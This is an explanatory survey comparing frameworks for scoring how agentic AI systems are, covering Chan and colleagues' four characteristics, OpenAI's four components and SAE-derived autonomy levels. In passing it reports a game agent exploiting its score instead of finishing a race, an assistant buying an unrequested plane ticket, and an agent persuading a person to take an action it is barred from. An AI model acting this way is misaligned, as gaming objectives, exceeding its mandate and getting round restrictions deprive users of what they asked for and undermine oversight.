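# Competing sets of dimensions for scoring how agentic AI systems are

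## What it means to score how agentic an AI system is

An AI agent is, loosely, a computer system that acts on its own to pursue a goal, with little or no human supervision. People now apply the word to chatbots, coding assistants, driverless cars and game-playing programs, which have little in common. Since 2023, several research groups have therefore asked how agentic a system is rather than whether it is an agent. This quantity is usually called agenticness, the degree to which a system has the properties associated with being an agent. The groups disagree about which properties those are, and each has published its own list.

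*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) uses the task of compiling a literature review to show how systems can be agentic to different degrees. Someone using a search engine types the queries, chooses promising results, reads the papers, looks through the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. The search engine does only one step. A more agentic system would need only the topic, and would then search, decide what is relevant and produce the document. In 2023 the closest system was WebGPT, an experimental language model that browsed the web to answer questions, and it could do only part of the job.

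Chan and colleagues add that the user of the second system would not be *able* to specify which papers were relevant, so the same change that saves the user work also takes away some control. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) makes the same point with driverless taxis. They would be useless to the public if riders had to specify every action on the way, and a car about to hit something has no time to consult anybody. The car therefore needs latitude, which reduces human oversight.

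Many systems would fall between the search engine and the automatic reviewer. One might suggest better queries, another might summarise the top results, and a third might draft the whole review but ask the user to approve each paper. It is hard to say where in that series a tool becomes an agent.

### Grading instead of sorting

The standard textbook definition does not draw a line between agents and non-agents either. In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their introduction to AI, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as motors. A search engine meets this definition because it takes in keystrokes and returns a page of links. So does a clock, which Russell and Norvig describe as a degenerate agent because it perceives nothing and its one action, moving its hands,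 is usually the right one. In a later edition, the chapter of the same title uses a pocket calculator instead, and Russell and Norvig concede that calling it an agent would "hardly aid our understanding" of it. Neither case counts against the definition, because they explicitly present the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

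Researchers have long disagreed about how to define an agent. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, recounts that the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term", and that a 1999 textbook reported no universally accepted definition. Bent also compares two recent papers from the same AI conference, one of which uses "agents" for language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions and the other for programs that learn to play hide and seek. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) still finds no agreement, with OpenAI and Anthropic stressing different properties in their definitions. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) does not choose among the definitions and instead follows Chan and colleagues in treating agency as a matter of degree.

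Chan and colleagues grade agency because of this lack of agreement. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues go further in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (OpenAI, December 2023). They see "no clear line" between agents and the AI systems of the time, such as GPT-4, which implies that even an agreed definition would draw the line at an arbitrary point.

There are also practical reasons to grade how agentic a system is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that a regulator without gradations will hold very different systems to the same standards, and so will either overburden a program that merely runs a fixed workflow or regulate an independently acting one too lightly. *Lost in Definition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that because "agentic AI" covers both basic chat assistants and complex autonomous workflows,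 an agency that buys by the label may get capabilities and risks it did not expect. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* suggests that policymakers could distinguish systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact. These practical uses are probably the strongest reason to grade, but they also place the greatest demands on a scale, because assessors need to agree on a system's level if its legal duties depend on it.

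Grading how agentic systems are still leaves a line between agents and non-agents. Bent keeps a minimum test for being an agent and grades only the systems that pass it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no separate test, but they hold that an entity without a goal is not an agent, so their line is at the bottom of a scale. The old disagreement over which systems are agents also continues as a disagreement over which properties to grade.

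Chan and colleagues and Shavit and colleagues both leave consciousness out of their dimensions, so a system can be highly agentic in their sense and feel nothing. Blame is not a dimension either, and a high score does not shift it onto the machine. Chan and colleagues compare the people behind a system to an employer, whom a court can hold liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm. Several schemes use the term *principal*, from law and economics, for the person or body on whose behalf a system acts.

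### Dimensions, levels and profiles

A *dimension* is one property that a scheme grades separately from the others. Autonomy is the most common. Some schemes only define their dimensions, so an assessor can call one system more autonomous than another but can't give either a number. Others divide each dimension into numbered *levels* and describe each one. The levels form an *ordered scale*, which means that a higher level indicates more of the property, but the steps between levels need not be the same size, just as the time gaps between first, second and third place in a race can differ. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a system's levels on all of a scheme's dimensions, taken together, its *agentic profile*.

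Many of the later scales derive from one for cars, which the engineering association SAE International first issued in 2014. The 2021 version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, has six levels that differ in how the human and the automation share the driving.

| Level | Name | What the automation does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
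| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives, under set conditions | Stays ready to take over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives under set conditions and reaches a safe state unaided if something fails | Rides as a passenger |
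| 5 | Full driving automation | Does the same wherever a typical driver could drive | Rides as a passenger |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt SAE International's levels of driving automation to AI agents in general, replacing the driver with the principal and driving with "tasks". The adaptation is natural, but it makes it easy to overlook the warnings SAE attached to its levels.

It calls them "nominal, rather than ordinal" and forbids fractional levels such as 2.5. The levels do rise in one respect, the share of the work that the human no longer does, but a higher level does not imply a better or more sophisticated system. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. A high level of autonomy is therefore weak evidence of high *capability*, meaning how well a system performs tasks,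 whatever it has permission to do.

SAE International also admits that its levels combine two axes, who does the driving and under what conditions. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in the conditions. Schemes that grade autonomy separately from *generality* (the breadth of tasks or domains in which a system works) keep roughly these two axes apart.

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" as imprecise, but the scales modelled on its levels use it anyway. In 1995, Russell and Norvig defined a system as autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than knowledge its designer built in, determines its behaviour. If a clockmaker foresees that a customer will fly to Australia on a certain day and builds in a six-hour correction, the clock will show the right time, but the intelligence belongs to the clockmaker. Russell and Norvig note in a footnote that "autonomous" had also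 come to mean free of immediate human control, and that they use it in a stronger sense. A chess program that looked up every move in a prepared table could play unsupervised, but it would have no autonomy by their definition. The SAE levels and the scales modelled on them grade freedom from supervision. Newer schemes that include learning tend to make it a separate dimension.

Adding up a system's scores on different dimensions is a mistake when the levels show only order, not how far apart they are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo driverless car at level 4 for autonomy and level 2 for generality. They rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, with its tools switched on, at level 3 for both. Each pair sums to 6. Renumbering the generality levels as 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 keeps them in the same order but puts Claude ahead, 7 to 6. Renumbering only the autonomy levels, as 0, 1, 2, 3, 5,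 6, also preserves their order but puts Waymo ahead, 7 to 6.

Even if the steps on each scale were equal, adding the scores would require someone to decide how many steps of generality one step of autonomy is worth, and an insurer worried about accidents would choose differently from an economist worried about jobs. Dimensions can also overlap. Chan and colleagues find that autonomy, in its ordinary sense, shares something with all four characteristics on their list, so a total that included it alongside them would count some things twice. They also hold that their characteristics raise agency "particularly in combination", which a plain sum doesn't reflect. An assessor can still safely compare systems dimension by dimension. One system ranks above another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The Waymo car and Claude each score higher than the other on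 some dimension, so neither ranks above the other.

### Model, system and deployment

Scoring how agentic a modern AI is also requires choosing what to score, and there are at least three candidates. The *model* is the trained network that turns an input into an output. The *system* is the model plus what developers build around it, including permissions, standing instructions, memory that lasts between sessions, and tools such as a web browser. A *deployment* is a system used in a particular setting, for particular people, under whatever supervision they give it.

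Shavit and colleagues illustrate the layers with a scheduling assistant. OpenAI trained the model, GPT-4, and runs the infrastructure that connects it to tools. Another company builds the app, chooses the instructions and supplies a template for the emailed invitations. A customer then opens a session and states the requirements for the schedule. All three affect how agentic the result is, even though the app company and the customer don't change the model. Similarly, in the literature review example, the same language model could power both a search box that returns summaries and the system that writes the whole document.

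Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its tools and environment. Memory lets a model carry a plan across sessions, and access to outside services lets it act where before it could only advise. Permissions matter as much, because a developer can require human approval before each action, even for a very capable model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that can be considered separately from capability.

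Cars raise the same difficulty, and SAE International settles part of it by assigning levels to the feature in use, not to the vehicle. One car may offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, and its owner may still drive it at Level 0. The level reflects the manufacturer's design intent because, in SAE International's view, no practical set of tests could establish it conclusively. A Level 4 prototype therefore remains Level 4 even while a test driver sits at the wheel, ready to intervene. Someone scoring the deployment would mark the same car lower because it is supervised, so two assessors could agree on every fact about the car and still report different levels.

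The schemes span about three years. Chan and colleagues published theirs in 2023, and OpenAI's followed that December in a paper by Shavit and colleagues. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence) also date from 2023. Several scales that grade only autonomy came later, including *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* in 2025. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme appeared in 2025, with a further version in 2026. Bent and the physicist Anthony Aguirre each proposed a scheme in 2025, and Lassiter and Bent returned to Bent's dimensions in 2026.

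## Chan and colleagues, 2023: four characteristics that increase agency

Chan and colleagues presented their scheme at a 2023 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Researchers in that field mostly study harm that algorithms have already done, but Chan and colleagues tried to anticipate harm from systems that companies were only starting to deploy. They also argued that the people who design a learning system do not control what it does, contrary to a fairly common view about programs. Bugs are one reason, but a learning system can also work as intended and still reach its goal by a route that nobody chose. They call this agency, in a deliberately narrow sense, and name four characteristics that increase it.

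*Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how. A payroll program that applies a tax table scores low because a programmer wrote down every step. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, scores much higher. Its designers gave it the goal of winning but did not write its strategy, and its famous move 37 looked like a mistake to many who saw it. The name is a little misleading, since it sounds like a fault in the instructions but refers to what the system can do without detailed ones.

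*Directness of impact* is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human in between. An image classifier that flags X-rays for a doctor scores low, because nothing happens until the doctor acts. The software that Google and DeepMind use to control cooling in data centres scores high. Directness doesn't depend on the size of the impact, so a thermostat in a garden shed scores just as high.

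*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve "a particular quantifiable objective". A program that picks its actions at random has none. A program that researchers trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, was very goal-directed, but towards the score rather than winning. It learned to leave the course and circle indefinitely, collecting points without ever finishing the race.

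*Long-term planning* is the degree to which a system's design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions over a long horizon. A recommender that shows whichever video the viewer is most likely to click next scores low. One that learns by trial and error to keep people watching for months scores high, because what it shows today changes what they will want later. The definition is broad, since a climate model that makes no decisions would still score high for predicting a century ahead.

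*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) condensed the four characteristics into one sentence and closed that gap. Under this definition, a system has more agency the more it pursues long-term goals by acting directly on the world, and the less it needs people to step in or tell it how. Systems that mainly make predictions now rank low, and a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4) is not an agent until someone connects it to tools.

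The scheme has no levels, weights or threshold. Agency increases with the characteristics, "particularly in combination", but Chan and colleagues do not work out how the characteristics combine. An example from *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests what they may have in mind. A company gives an agent the standing goal of hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens résumés, holds interviews, makes the decisions and studies how the recruits turn out, so a bias in its choices could go unnoticed for years. The bias would be easier to catch if a manager made the final decision, because somebody would look at each candidate, or if the company wrote the screening rules, because an auditor could read them. In either case, the system would still be high on the other characteristics.

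That is a reason to look at the characteristics together, but it gives no rule for comparing a system that is high on two of them with one that is middling on all four. Chan and colleagues leave metrics to future work. They also suggest that society might agree on a threshold of agency above which nobody may use a system in fields such as energy, finance or criminal justice, but their scheme is far from able to support such a threshold.

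### Where the four characteristics come from

Three of the four characteristics come from principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies delegation. Suppose a landlord who lives abroad hires a manager for a block of flats. The manager deals with tenants and builders in person (directness of impact), works towards a steady income over many years (long-term planning), and decides without instructions which repairs to do first (underspecification). The manager also has information the landlord lacks and some different goals, such as doing less work. Chan and colleagues put humans in the landlord's place and algorithmic systems in the manager's.

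Goal-directedness comes from AI research rather than economics. Economists can assume that the manager wants something, an assumption nobody can make about a program. Russell and Norvig's textbook defines a rational agent as one that selects the action it expects to maximise a performance measure, and researchers in reinforcement learning train systems to maximise a numerical reward.

Adding goal-directedness rules out a system that acts on the world for months without instructions or a goal, like a program that posts random text to a website. It also accounts for the machine equivalent of the manager's easy week, because the objective a program maximises can differ from what people wanted, as the boat's score did. The words "as if" are in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing intentions to a thing is justified when it helps to predict what the thing does.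 An assessor therefore doesn't have to settle whether a machine really wants anything.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) objects that recent definitions, including this one, rely on undefined terms such as "action" and "goal". It recommends a causal test instead, under which a system is an agent if it would change its behaviour after learning that its decisions affect the world differently. A sprinkler on a timer is not an agent under this test, because it would keep to the same schedule even if the water were killing the grass. The test is more precise, but it sorts systems into agents and non-agents, which Chan and colleagues were trying to avoid.

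### Autonomy and the factory robot

Chan and colleagues deliberately leave autonomy off the list, though most people would expect to find it there. They consider it closest to directness of impact, but think it "combines distinct phenomena" that they want to keep separate.

Chan and colleagues use the roboticist George Bekey's definition of autonomy as the ability to operate for a long period without a human operator. Many factory robots are highly autonomous in this sense, but Chan and colleagues hold that they "do not have agency" because they work only inside a factory and affect only the product they are making.

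Chan and colleagues' conclusion is roughly right, but their reasons do not come from their own list of characteristics. A robot that welds car doors, for example, is high on directness because it acts on the metal without a human intermediary. It is low on underspecification because an engineer programmed every movement, and low on long-term planning because it repeats a fixed sequence. Goal-directedness is harder to score. The robot acts as if it were designed to make good welds until a door arrives crooked, and then it welds the wrong spot. The robot therefore has little agency on the four characteristics. It is odd for Chan and colleagues to say it has none, since they treat agency as a matter of degree.

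Confinement and a lack of side effects are not among the four characteristics, and treating them as reasons to deny agency would exclude too much. AlphaGo acts only on the board and the data-centre software only adjusts the cooling, yet Chan and colleagues cite both in describing the rise of more agentic systems. If the factory replaced the welder with a robot that worked out for itself how to assemble a new model of car, the robot would have much more agency by the four characteristics but still none by the stated reasons, because it would still be indoors and affect only the car.

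The example does support leaving autonomy out. The welder and the self-taught assembler can run for equally long without an operator, so they are equally autonomous by Bekey's definition, but they differ in underspecification. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about automated decision-making, such as software that applies a benefits agency's rules without a clerk, where somebody still wrote the rules. The drawback of leaving autonomy out is that most readers and regulators look for that word, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, among others, later made it a separate dimension.

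### Does talk of agency hide the people responsible?

Critics worry that calling a program an agent hides the people behind it. The website AI Myths discusses the headline "AI can now design cities, but should we let it?" Researchers had surveyed people about which street images they found beautiful, then used machine learning to edit the ugly ones to match. A reader who knows this is more likely to ask whose taste the survey recorded, and whether the tool would help to gentrify a neighbourhood, than one who thinks an AI did it all by itself. Such wording can also hide workers, such as the reviewers who listen to recordings from voice assistants. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent AI is a tool* similarly argues that talk of machine superiority appears to move agency from people to machines, but really moves it to whoever designs and controls the machines.

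Chan and colleagues agree with nearly all of this but draw the opposite conclusion. In keeping with their comparison to a negligent employer, they want to hold companies, developers and regulators accountable, and to examine the economic incentives and company cultures that push developers to hurry. But they argue that people who rule out machine agency in advance will not notice when they are handing over their own. A company that lets a system choose its own methods has given up some control, and it is easier to blame the company for doing so if everyone admits it happened.

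Some evidence suggests that the worry is justified. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 British and American participants one of three stories in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame 87 out of 100 and the AI's 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the method, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. When the AI chose the goal as well, the ratings hardly changed.

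The choice of means shifted the blame, and this is almost exactly what Chan and colleagues call underspecification. In a further experiment that added the developer to the story, participants judged the developer highly causal too, which lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI. So people do excuse the user of an underspecified system, but they also see the developer as a cause when the story mentions one. The three stories differed in what the system did, not in whether they called it an agent or a tool, so they are better evidence about agentic behaviour than about agentic vocabulary.

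California has since adopted something close to Chan and colleagues' position. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Under the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or point to the fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts reports that some AI developers had tried the forbidden defence, so the critics' concern had some basis. But the statute addresses that concern by barring the defence, without requiring anyone to deny that the system acted autonomously.

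### Goals that nobody can measure

The definition of goal-directedness suits a chess engine, which scores each position and picks the move that leads to the best score it can find, so an observer who knows the scoring can predict its play. The definition fits less well when someone asks a language model for a tactful email to a colleague. The model was trained on a quantifiable objective, predicting the next word of a text, but the user wants tact, which nobody has a number for. This was already a problem in 2023, because Chan and colleagues' own examples include AutoGPT, a program that calls GPT-4 repeatedly to carry out a high-level request.

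The definition also makes it hard to tell a lack of effort from a lack of skill. A weak chess program that does its best to win will often play moves that a winning program would not, so it looks less goal-directed than it is. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to correct for this. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it like this:

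goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score the model's abilities allow − random score)

In one task, Everitt and colleagues asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements with random errors. Suppose random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill should allow 17 cm, and it builds 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5. A model that measures poorly would still score 1 if it did as well as its skill allowed. To find out what each model could do, they tested the component skills separately. Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

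This separates effort from skill quite neatly, but it requires a score. Block towers have one, whereas an assessor would have to invent one for the tactful email, and the result would depend on the score chosen. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that behaviour rarely shows whether a system has a particular goal or a slightly more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match or winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, only a sign of how well some formal model fits the system.

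That may be too strong, but even very simple settings produce ambiguous cases. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through small mazes towards a goal square. Some mazes contained a key that opened nothing. The model nearly always reached the goal, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. An observer could call that a distraction or a second goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore look at the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour, and they note that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems. A scheme that considers only behaviour therefore relies heavily on the assessor's judgement when the system is a language model.

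### Generality, competence and the first AI Agent Index

The list does not include generality, which people often associate with capable agents. Chan and colleagues discuss it separately, saying that systems that work across many tasks are plausibly more useful "regardless of how agentic they are". DeepMind's Gato, a 2022 model that could play Atari games, caption images and control a robot, does not score higher for its range. AlphaGo, which can only play Go, could match a general-purpose assistant on every characteristic except directness.

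The four characteristics also leave out competence, and there is a good case for doing so. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, point out that the usual tests of AI agents measure how many tasks they complete, which mixes agency with intelligence. A regulator who can separate the two can allow a hospital to use a very capable system and still limit how independently it acts.

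But Chan and colleagues do not fully separate agency from competence. They define underspecification as the degree to which a system *can accomplish* a goal without detailed instructions, so a system that gets better at its job will tend to score higher. They more or less accept this when they describe "emergent agency", a by-product of general improvement. Their example is that language models reason much better over many steps when prompted to think step by step, which helps with long tasks.

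*The AI Agent Index*, a public database whose first edition appeared in February 2025, "loosely" characterises agentic systems as those that show a combination of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics to some significant degree. The scheme has no cut-off for deciding which systems qualify, so the index's compilers used ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could search the web, as a yardstick. They left out systems that were not meaningfully more agentic than that, including IBM's WatsonX. This is a sensible way to use a scheme without levels, but readers can't check the judgements because the 33 fields recorded for each system include no rating on any of the four characteristics.

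The compilers also excluded systems that could not do a diverse range of tasks, such as tools that only propose fixes for software issues. They had to add this test of generality themselves. They ended up with 67 systems.

They also reworded the characteristics, in two cases substantially.

| Characteristic | Chan and colleagues | *The AI Agent Index* |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Can accomplish a given goal without a concrete specification of how | Much the same |
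| Directness of impact | Affects the world with no human in between | Affects the world with little or no human mediation |
| Goal-directedness | Acts as if designed or trained for a quantifiable objective | Acts as if pursuing a particular objective |
| Long-term planning | Makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead | Reasons about a problem, makes a plan and carries it out step by step |

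Dropping "quantifiable" makes room for the tactful email but makes the test vaguer. The change to long-term planning is larger because it removes the time horizon. A language model that writes a plan and finishes the job in two minutes now qualifies. A recommender that has learned to keep people watching for months without forming an explicit plan may not, though it is among the systems that most worried Chan and colleagues, because it has an incentive to change what its users want. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), replaced the list with autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality, and required all four.

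## OpenAI, 2023: complex goals, complex environments, adaptability and independent execution

OpenAI's scheme takes up about a page of a white paper that is mainly about how to run AI agents safely. Shavit and colleagues published the paper in December 2023, six months after Chan and colleagues presented their four characteristics. It proposes practices such as having a person approve large payments and making sure that somebody can always switch the agent off. Shavit and colleagues needed to define the systems they had in mind, but they say in a footnote that many or all of the practices would also apply under other definitions.

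OpenAI's 2023 paper defines agenticness as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". Its opening example is an assistant asked to help bake a chocolate cake that evening. The assistant works out the ingredients, finds shops that sell them, and has them delivered with a printed recipe. The paper divides agenticness into four components and illustrates each with two examples, one of which ranks higher on that component. Like Chan and colleagues' work, it gives no levels or weights.

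### The four components

*Goal complexity* covers how hard the system's goal would be for a human to achieve and how wide a range of goals the system could achieve. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law has higher goal complexity than a classifier that can only label them "programming" or "law". The goal can also include targets for reliability, speed and safety, so translating a contract in one minute is presumably a more complex goal than translating it by next week. Human difficulty is a convenient measure, but an odd one for machines. Most people find it hard to multiply two twenty-digit numbers and easy to fold a towel, but the reverse has long been true for machines.

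*Environmental complexity* is the complexity of the environments in which the system can achieve its goal. An environment is more complex if it spans several domains, involves several parties, requires work over a long period or requires several external tools. In Shavit and colleagues' example, a system that plays any board game expertly has more environmental complexity than one that plays only chess. They treat long time horizons as one feature of the environment, whereas Chan and colleagues made them part of a separate characteristic.

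Goals and environments are hard to score separately. Arranging a meeting for five busy people involves several parties, which makes the environment complex. Having several parties also makes the job hard for a human, which makes the goal complex. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) sorts the factors in existing definitions into three clusters and puts goals and environments together in one of them.

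*Adaptability* is how well the system reacts to novel or unexpected circumstances. Rule-based customer-service software is less adaptable than a human representative. If a customer wants a parcel redirected because the street has flooded, the software can help only if a programmer foresaw the request, whereas a person can improvise. Adaptability in this sense doesn't require learning, so a system that handles the request well but remembers nothing the next day is still adaptable.

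*Independent execution* is the extent to which the system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. The paper's example is a car at SAE International's Level 3, which can drive itself under certain conditions and so has more independent execution than a car that a human must operate continuously.

Shavit and colleagues leave goal-directedness off their list because they assume that an agentic system can be modelled as having goals, and they count following a user's instructions as a goal. An assessor therefore doesn't have to decide whether a language model really pursues anything. But the scores don't distinguish a system that abandons its task to do something else from one that tries and fails.

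The components apply to a whole system, not just the model inside it. Shavit and colleagues observe that developers were already raising language models' scores by adding features to them. For example, letting a model run code helps with independent execution, and giving it a web browser helps with adaptability.

### What agenticness is not

Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from consciousness, moral patienthood (having interests that matter morally), self-motivation and human likeness. They exclude self-motivation because they generally have in mind systems that pursue goals set by humans, in environments chosen by humans. They accept, though, that people may see a humanlike system as more agentic than it is.

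A system does not need a body to be agentic. Shavit and colleagues hold that many digital systems are more agentic than most robots, though they add that physical consequences can raise the stakes, as with a driverless car. They also call agenticness "conceptually distinct" from how well a system performs a given task and from how general its capabilities are.

The exclusions of consciousness, self-motivation, human likeness and embodiment fit the four components well. The exclusions of generality and performance do not.

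### Generality under other names

The two board-game systems both play expertly and differ only in breadth. Shavit and colleagues rank one higher because it can "succeed under a far greater range of environments". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use almost the same pair on their separate scale for generality, placing mastery of a single game at level 1 and mastery of board games at level 2. In this example, OpenAI's environmental complexity and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality are the same property.

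Goal complexity includes breadth even more explicitly, since it covers how wide a range of goals a system could achieve. A chess program that learns Go may therefore score higher on both environmental and goal complexity, because Go adds a new environment and a new goal. Later authors have also read the components as including breadth. *AI Agents and Agentic AI* (2025), a review for the manufacturing industry, describes goal complexity as the "range and difficulty" of a system's tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues give the range of tasks and domains as their first example of what makes an environment complex.

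Shavit and colleagues can reasonably argue that generality can enable agency without being part of it. They write that gains in performance and generality may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent in certain contexts, and cite Google DeepMind's levels of AGI. The cake assistant, for example, could not do its job with only one skill, because it has to understand recipes, compare shops and fill in a delivery form.

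Their examples of real systems fit this defence. They describe GPT-4, which could discuss almost anything, as very different from the popular idea of an agent. They count Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov, among earlier agentic systems, although it could only play chess. So generality is neither sufficient nor necessary for a system to be agentic.

Greater generality can still raise a system's score. Suppose a chess program already plays whole games unsupervised, and its developers then teach it draughts and backgammon. The new games don't enable it to act as an agent, because it already could, but they raise its score on OpenAI's scheme. If "conceptually distinct" means only that generality and agenticness are not the same thing, the same is true of independent execution, which is one of the four components.

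A scheme that excluded generality would have to grade the hardest single goal and the most complex single environment that a system can handle. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, comes close to this. It ranks a system that plays StarCraft II, a sophisticated strategy video game, above one that plays several simpler Atari games, so difficulty outweighs breadth. But it also allows that a more agentic system may pursue "a variety of different goals". OpenAI's scheme does count generality, though whether a scheme should is a separate question.

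### Freedom to act without success

Performance is part of the scheme because Shavit and colleagues describe every component in terms of what a system can achieve or how well it copes. Even independent execution requires that the system "reliably achieve its goals", so a system that acts without supervision but gets everything wrong scores low.

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" opens with an example in which a user outside Japan tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. Instead of buying them locally, the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Most people would say this assistant had too much freedom, but if it often makes mistakes like this, it has little independent execution by OpenAI's definition.

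Toner and colleagues saw a milder version of this at their workshop in May 2024. They asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it got both the title and the location wrong. In earlier tests, it had once chosen the right book but the wrong branch, and had once got both right. Its success varied between attempts, though nothing suggests that it had more freedom on one than on another.

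The difference grows with the length of the task. Shavit and colleagues point out that agents often need long sequences of correct actions, so that rare errors compound. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent and any error ruins the job, then:

chance of finishing *n* steps = *p*ⁿ

A system that is right 95% of the time at each step finishes about 36% of 20-step jobs, and one that is right 99% of the time finishes about 82%. Improving each step by four percentage points would greatly raise the system's independent execution, even if its users gave it the same permissions as before.

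The Level 3 car is an awkward example because SAE International's levels reflect design intent. A Level 3 car that drives badly is still Level 3, but under OpenAI's wording each failure would reduce its independent execution.

Success matters because it makes a system useful and can also make it harder to control. Shavit and colleagues devote a section to the benefits of agentic systems, and an assistant that buys the wrong things doesn't provide those benefits. They also warn that hard-coded restrictions may work less well as agenticness increases, because an agent that is allowed to send emails but not to take some other action could persuade a person to take that action instead. An incompetent agent would be less likely to persuade them.

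But people who want to prevent accidents also need to know what a system is free to do, and the four components don't measure this. A company could give a poor system more permissions than a good one, including the use of its credit card. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that even a less capable agent can act autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades only the autonomy that an organisation allows, on five levels from "hands on" to "mind off". At level 2, the agent makes suggestions and humans carry them out. At level 3, the agent acts, but people can interrupt it and reverse what it does. The cheesecake assistant would score high on this scale because it was free to buy the ticket.

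### What later authors kept and changed

Several authors have adopted the OpenAI definition almost unchanged. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) calls it useful and stresses that all the components are matters of degree, but also counts retraining a language model on new data as a form of adaptability. That stretches the term, because people usually make the decision to retrain a model, while Shavit and colleagues were describing how the system itself handles unexpected situations. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) keeps all four components but renames independent execution "autonomy". The new name is more familiar but makes it easier to forget that the original component depends on the system succeeding.

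Toner and colleagues keep OpenAI's goal and environmental complexity, combine adaptability with independent planning, and add direct action, which they thought was missing and which is close to Chan and colleagues' directness of impact. Their example is a chatbot that advises a human hacker. Its independent execution is hard to score under OpenAI's scheme. If its goal is to give good advice, it can do that without supervision and scores high, but if the goal is to break into a computer, it depends on the human for every step. Under Toner and colleagues' scheme, the chatbot scores low on direct action either way, and a system that carries out the intrusion itself is more agentic.

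A 2024 adaptation of OpenAI's definition also brings back permission. Bent reports that a nonprofit advocacy group borrowed the definition under the name "agenticity" and paired it with "agentiality", the degree to which a system is authorised to represent its user. A shopping assistant that works for the shop could be high on agenticity and low on agentiality. The addition is sensible because the four components don't cover whose interests a system serves.

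*Simply explained*, by the consultancy EY, uses OpenAI's four component names, adds generality and impact, and treats goal complexity and independent execution as the two primary dimensions. Unless EY defines goal and environmental complexity more narrowly than OpenAI does, a system that learns a new game could score higher on both of them and on generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid most of this overlap by using "goal complexity" mainly for how far a goal breaks down into subgoals, and leaving breadth to generality. Bent also builds on the four components and adds temporal coherence as a fifth dimension.

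OpenAI now uses a much shorter definition of agents, which Lassiter and Bent quote as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". This definition keeps independence and success but drops complexity and adaptability, so a program that pays the same electricity bill every month would arguably qualify.

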